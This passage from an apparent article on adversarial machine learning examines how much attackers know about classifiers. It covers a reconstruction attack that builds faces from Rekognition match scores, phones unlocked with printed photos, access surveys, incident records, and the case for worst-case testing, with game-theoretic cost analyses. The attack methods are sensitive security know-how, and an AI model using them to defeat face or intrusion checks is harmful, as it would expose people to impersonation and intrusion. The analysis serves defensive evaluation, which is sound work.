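The method resembles the extraction of a linear classifier from its answers. The attacker submits 100 faces that she chose in advance. Each score tells her roughly how close the victim's template is to the vector of a known face, which gives her approximately one linear equation:

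score ≈ x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d·y_d

The x values describe the face the attacker submitted, and the y values are the victim's unknown template. She has fewer equations than unknowns, so she can't recover the template exactly, but she can estimate it well enough to generate a matching face.

She also doesn't know the x values that Amazon's network would give her faces, so she uses the values from a surrogate network. This works because two faces that get similar x values from one well-trained face recognition network usually get similar values from another.

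Kim and colleagues measured how much this substitution weakens the attack by running the earlier attack on a network they could inspect. The generated face had an average similarity of 0.33 to the victim's when the attacker relied on a surrogate, and 0.46 when she knew the network. Better-chosen test faces and a perfect method for turning the estimate back into a picture raised the similarity to 0.64. So the secrecy of the network caused less than half of the attack's total error, and an attacker can work on the rest without learning anything about the target.

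They also attacked open-source systems at thresholds where about one stranger in a million would match, so an impostor trying strangers' faces would need about a million attempts on average. With 100 scores, the attack succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time, depending on the system. A strict threshold therefore protects much less against an attacker who can see scores than its false match rate suggests.

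The attack's main weakness is that it needs the scores. A bank that uses such a service can withhold them and tell the customer only whether she has passed. The researchers submitted image files, so the result doesn't show that anyone could hold the generated face up to a camera and get past a check for fakes. It isn't clear whether Amazon has changed Rekognition in response.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a physical attack that uses an optical illusion from the theater to fool five face recognition models and three detectors of fakes. The attack needs no access to the models or their scores. However, all five recognition models were open source, so we don't yet know how well the illusion works on commercial products.

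### Phones that accept a photograph

The British consumer organization Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64%) with a printed photograph of the owner. The testers didn't need to know anything about the phones' classifiers.

The share of phones that a photo can fool has not fallen steadily. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reports that 19 of 48 phones, or about 40%, failed in an early round of testing. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. According to Which?, the failing phones came from 13 brands, including Samsung, Motorola and Xiaomi. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) describes similar tests by a consumers' association. Of the phones the association had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale, 69% failed, compared with 43% in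 its results three years earlier.

These percentages are shares of phone models, not of attempts or owners, so a popular phone counts the same as an obscure one. They don't cover fingerprint readers, which many of the same phones have.

Some makers have fixed the weakness in their newer models. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones all failed, while the Galaxy S26 series and the newest Google Pixels passed. Apple's Face ID was much harder to trick. Biometric Update attributes this to depth sensing, which lets an iPhone tell a face from a flat picture. That protection doesn't depend on secrecy, since an attacker who knows about the depth sensor still can't fool it with an ordinary photograph.

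The tests don't show whether software updates have since made the phones that failed safer. A phone whose camera takes only flat pictures has less information for telling a face from a photograph, so an update may not be enough. Some makers now warn users about the risk when they set up face unlock, but Biometric Update reports that many Android phones, including models from OnePlus and Motorola, still show no warning.

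## Whether a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows everything

A phone that unlocks for a printed photograph is insecure whatever its attackers know. Attackers' knowledge matters more when a defence stops uninformed attackers, because testers must then decide how much to tell the simulated attacker. Whether researchers should test against an attacker with full knowledge is a separate question from whether such attackers exist. Biggio and colleagues, for example, gave their simulated spammer the filters' weights only so that they could compare filter designs.

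### What companies let outsiders see

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work on AI systems, recruited between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI developers. About half of the respondents had models in production, and about 14% worked in cybersecurity. Each described one project. The table shows how many said third parties could reach each part of their system. The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some people skipped questions.

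| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

An attacker needs a classifier's parameters and a way to submit inputs to evade it with full knowledge. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, gave third parties both. The share who let third parties submit inputs, with or without access to the parameters, was 34.6%.

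Most respondents who let outsiders submit inputs either allowed very few or set no limit. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 over the whole time the model was available, and about 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the 11 query-based evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues looked up needed that many. They conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour, as Miller and colleagues had argued in 2017.

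However, the survey measured the access that companies grant. It counted employees and clients separately from third parties, and it couldn't count attackers who steal a model or extract it from a product. A developer whose model ships inside a phone app might answer that outsiders can't reach it, although Sun and colleagues copied many such models from device memory. Of the respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. If the original models are public, an attacker may have partial knowledge of systems that their owners consider closed. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher than their figures. Their sample also wasn't random and leaned toward Europe and North America.

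They found no statistically significant link between how much respondents knew about security and whether outsiders could reach their models. They suspect that the business model or the application matters more. Google's reasons for releasing Magika fit this explanation.

The survey asked how secret the model's features were and how likely the respondent was to notice an attack. Both questions would have been especially useful here, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale, and the researchers couldn't draw any conclusions from them.

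### Attacks on record

Even an attacker who could obtain the parameters may not bother. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, researchers from universities and industry, published *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients."* According to elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

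In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed individual cases, mostly from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American research organization. They added well-known studies that claimed to be practical. They had eight cases after excluding those without independent documentation and those in which people had fooled a system without any technical method.

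| Case | Who was behind it | What they knew about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that passed Cylance's antivirus program | researchers, who told the company | the relevant part, from taking the product apart |
| Code and training data of a face recognition service left open online | no known attacker | would have allowed full knowledge |
| A printed patch on a hat that disrupts face recognition | academics | full knowledge |
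| A sound that defeats speaker verification | academics | full knowledge |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter | researchers, who told the company | a surrogate, built from data the filter added to emails |
| A copy of a translation service | academics | answers to queries |
| Fraud against a Chinese government tax system | criminals | no inside knowledge |
| Copying of Google's search results by Bing | Microsoft, according to Google | search results only |

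Only the last two cases involved anyone with a motive other than research, and Microsoft denied having copied Google in the way Google described. The only clear crime is the tax fraud, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Like the testers who unlocked phones with a photograph, they needed pictures of other people but didn't need to know a network's parameters.

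Raff and colleagues consider it "impractical" for most companies to worry about attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. An intruder who can alter a medical scan to fool a classifier could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. Malware authors can hide their code with ordinary packing software instead of studying the classifier. The researchers make exceptions for models stolen in an earlier break-in and models shipped to customers, as Cylance's was. Yandex's leak and Chrome's phishing filter show that both exceptions are realistic, although the Yandex leak exposed few trained models.

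The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment, not on measured attack rates. The records they used also omit any attack that nobody noticed or reported. A spam message that gets through because its sender computed a gradient looks the same in the inbox as one that gets through by luck. The sender has no reason to explain the method, and a company that works it out may prefer to keep quiet. The records are good evidence that criminals often succeed with simpler methods, but weak evidence that nobody uses the advanced ones. The records are also at least three years old. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues, but they reviewed recent research papers and didn't search for new incidents.

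### Network intrusion detectors

The argument that outsiders lack knowledge is strongest for network intrusion detectors. An organisation's detector watches traffic on the internal network and sends alerts to the people who run it. An attacker doesn't learn whether her traffic raised an alert, so elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that she can query the detector at all. They think it highly improbable that she would know the parameters of a detector the organisation built itself. If the organisation bought its detector, she might be able to buy the same one, but her copy may behave differently on another network.

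They set out the attacker's problem as an attack tree, a diagram of everything she has to achieve for an attack to work. She has to find out which features the detector computes and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. Then she has to alter her packets so that those features change in the right way, while the packets still reach their destination and do harm. If she falsifies a packet's length in its header, the receiving computer discards the packet. Some features describe the victim's replies, which she doesn't control. Others depend on one another, so she can't lengthen a connection while shortening all the gaps between its packets.

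Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker has broken in and can see the detector's output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could try different changes until one worked, and wouldn't need gradients.

The researchers think three routes in their tree are at least partly feasible. The attacker can change her traffic blindly, look for indirect signs of how the detector responded, or train a surrogate on data like the target's. None of these requires knowing the detector's parameters. They also report that regular retraining can make gradient attacks less effective, even when the new training data contains no attacks.

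They consider it highly unlikely that an attacker would learn the features from an insider, but they give no figures for how often insiders disclose such information. An employer can reasonably expect most outsiders to know little about its detector, but the Geedge leak shows that outsiders may later learn more.

### The case for assuming the worst

Even if attackers with full knowledge are rare, the main reason to test a defence against them is the poor record of defences tested only against weaker attackers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting altered inputs and defeated all of them with attacks designed for the purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and eight colleagues, advises researchers to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. Even Miller and colleagues, who doubt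 that attackers usually know so much, acknowledge that quite a few defences have failed once somebody targeted them specifically. They mention a detector trained on known attacks that did poorly against an unfamiliar one.

A defence that works only while its design is secret may stop working when the design leaks, and the operator might not hear about the leak. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge shows in advance how much protection would be left. The researcher also doesn't have to guess which parts of the system an attacker will discover, since an attacker who knows less can't do better than the best attack available to one who knows everything.

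Tests with an uninformed attacker have a less obvious weakness. The researcher has to choose the attacker's methods and may choose badly. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found an example in research on transfer. Earlier benchmarks had built their altered images only on ordinary surrogates, even when the target had special protection against altered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best such attack raised the error rate of protected targets by 4.61 percentage points. When the researchers used a protected model as the surrogate, the best attack raised it by 17.19 points. The attacker still knew nothing specific about the target, but the better choice of surrogate made the increase almost four times as large. The earlier tests had therefore overstated how well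 protected targets resist an uninformed attacker.

Researchers can test a defence against an attacker with full knowledge even if they believe such knowledge is unrealistic. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy call full knowledge of an intrusion detector "highly unrealistic" but deliberately give it to their attacker. They reason that a detector that withstands this attacker should withstand a real one more easily.

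Researchers trained about 2,200 versions of a neural network that classifies network traffic, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the function inside each artificial neuron. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool. The design they recommend has one hidden layer, about 30 of the 123 available features, and a common function called ReLU. When the attacker could make large changes to the features, she fooled this network less than 30% of the time. She fooled networks with four and five hidden layers more than half the time, even though only these larger networks had been through adversarial training.

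But part of their explanation for this result weakens it. ReLU's output and slope are both zero for negative inputs, which hides some of the gradient that the attacker needs. This effect, called gradient masking, doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary farther away. In the 2016 tests by Papernot and colleagues, a surrogate's gradient worked better than the network's own for a similar reason. elShehaby and Matrawy tested three attacks, all of which used the target's own gradient. They consider blind changes, which need no gradient, the most practical threat to intrusion detectors, but they didn't test the small network against them. A test that grants full knowledge finds the worst case only if the attack makes the best use of that knowledge, so the small network may be less robust than it looks, even against attackers who know less than the one in the test.

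A failed test can also mislead. A designer who required defences to survive full disclosure would have rejected Gmail's keyed file-type classifier, although it stopped the attacks that Nasr and colleagues had developed. The designer would also have to reject ordinary encryption if "everything" included the key.

Testing a classifier in isolation also exaggerates what an attacker can achieve. The researchers who evaded Proofpoint's classifier left several other parts of the company's spam protection untouched, and Raff and colleagues consider the remaining risk low. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary encryption of the connection would stop an attacker who intercepts and alters an image on its way to the classifier, even if she knew every parameter.

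### A known classifier and an unknown detector

In their 2017 review, Miller and colleagues accepted in only two situations that an attacker would have full knowledge of the classifier. In their 2019 review, they accepted the argument that secrecy is unreliable and called such knowledge plausible. They still doubted that the attacker would also know the detector, so they proposed testing a defence against an attacker who knows the classifier but nothing about the detector.

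With this concession, Miller and colleagues give up most of the 2017 objection to studies that assume full knowledge of a classifier, and move the argument to the detector, which many of those studies didn't include. They also come closer to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the detector as the key. But the detector is a poor key, because an operator can't choose one at random from billions of possibilities and has to design or train another to replace it.

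Publishing a detector also lets attackers read its design, so its secrecy then depends on their not knowing which operators use it. With many detectors available, a single guess is unlikely to be right, but an attacker could look for inputs that get past several of the most popular ones.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows why it is useful to test a detector both against attackers who know about it and against attackers who don't. The attacker's success rate peaked at about 13% without knowledge of the detector and about 25% with it. From the 13% alone, an operator couldn't have told how much of the protection depended on secrecy, while the 25% alone could have understated how well the detector works in normal use. With both numbers, the operator can see that the detector stops most of these attacks even after a leak, and that secrecy roughly halves the number that succeed. A cleverer attack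 might raise either number.

According to the same review, researchers should state what the defender knows as well as what the attacker knows. Someone who both designs a defence and runs the attack against it can easily use knowledge from one role in the other. For example, if she adjusts the detector's threshold after seeing how the attack behaves, she gives the defender knowledge that a real operator wouldn't have. The defence will then look better than it is, however much she told the attacker.

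### When protection is worth its cost

An operator who learns that a classifier fails against a fully informed attacker still has to decide whether to do anything about it. Robust classifiers, which resist altered inputs, usually make more mistakes on unaltered ones. Raff and colleagues work out how many extra mistakes are acceptable. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier and that the robust one makes no more mistakes under attack than it usually does.

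Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust classifier gives up. If every mistake costs the same, the ordinary classifier's error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

and the robust classifier's is

1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary classifier is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, down to 94.05%. The mildest adversarial training that Nasr and colleagues tested lowered Magika's 99% accuracy by about two points. By this formula, it would have been worthwhile only if at least about 2% of all files were attacks. The formula also assumes that the robust classifier stops every attack, which this one didn't.

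Mistakes rarely cost the same, though. Suppose a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake. The break-even point becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100 and the same 1% of attacks, the operator could give up about 48 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues therefore say that banks, governments and companies that supply models to others should take robustness seriously, but that most companies can wait. They expect this to change as companies improve their ordinary security, because attacking the classifier will eventually become the easiest option.

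The formula treats every attack on the ordinary classifier as successful, which is roughly true when the attacker has full knowledge. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with full knowledge succeeded 100% of the time and those with imperfect knowledge at most 33%. An operator who expects only attackers with imperfect knowledge should therefore accept a smaller loss of accuracy in exchange for a defence. The worst-case test shows what an attack could do, but the operator also needs the evidence from surveys and incident records to estimate how often attacks will happen and how much the attackers will know.

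### What it costs to announce a defense

An operator can also keep a single fact secret, such as whether it has defended its model. Fenaux and colleagues asked what an operator loses by announcing this. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some ordinary ("undefended") and others built to withstand altered images ("defended"). The attacker can't see or query the target, so she builds altered images on a surrogate model and must choose a defended or an undefended one. She usually does better if the surrogate is the same kind as the target.

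The table shows one attack's results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each number is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces whether it will defend the model, the attacker can pick the surrogate that works best against that choice. She uses an undefended surrogate against an undefended target, causing an error rate of 58.16%, and a defended surrogate against a defended target, causing 36.41%. The operator therefore defends the model, because that gives the lower error rate.

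If the operator keeps its choice secret, it can choose at random. Let q be the probability that it uses an undefended model. The expected error rate depends on the surrogate:

- with an undefended surrogate, 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q;
- with a defended surrogate, 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

The attacker will choose whichever surrogate produces the higher error rate, so the operator does best where the two rates are equal. That gives 29.72q = 6.40, or q ≈ 0.215. Both surrogates then produce an error rate of 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.215 ≈ 36.07%. If the operator used the undefended model more than about 21.5% of the time, the attacker would gain by switching to an undefended surrogate. In the equilibrium, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate about 5% of the time.

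Announcing the choice therefore raises the operator's error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about 34 more mistakes in 10,000 altered images. The increase is small because the operator gains little from surprise. An undefended target lowers the error rate by 1.57 points if the attacker uses a defended surrogate, but raises it by 28.15 points if she uses an undefended one, so the operator can risk an undefended target only about one time in five.

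The operator could also publish the odds without losing anything. An attacker who knows that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time still can't get more than 36.07%, because both of her options give the same result. Like systems that pick a defence at random for each input, the operator only has to hide which one it has picked. In the game of Fenaux and colleagues, an operator that makes an announcement has to commit to one model, so it loses the 0.34 points because it gives up the random choice.

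Even the 0.34 points say little about resistance to attack. Without any attack, the undefended models misclassify 24.22% of images on average and the defended ones 28.34%. The table includes these ordinary mistakes. Subtracting them leaves only the mistakes that the attack adds:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 points | 1.67 points |
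| Defended | 10.62 points | 8.07 points |

Now the defended model is better whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The operator would always choose it, so the attacker would know this without being told, and secrecy would not help. The original gap comes from the undefended models' better accuracy on ordinary images.

The game also treats every image as an attack. If the operator announces its choice, the table's numbers imply that the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall when fewer than about 16% of images are attacks. For many operators, whether to defend the model at all would matter far more than whether to announce the choice.

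Across nine attacks on two collections of images, announcing the choice left the operator worse off in 11 of 18 cases, and never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack for each situation, the loss fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and to zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues take the results as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, but differences this small are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

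They also don't show that openness does little harm in general. The attacker in this game learns one fact with two possible values, and never learns the target's parameters, design or training data. Publishing those can harm the defender much more, as the attacks on Magika showed.
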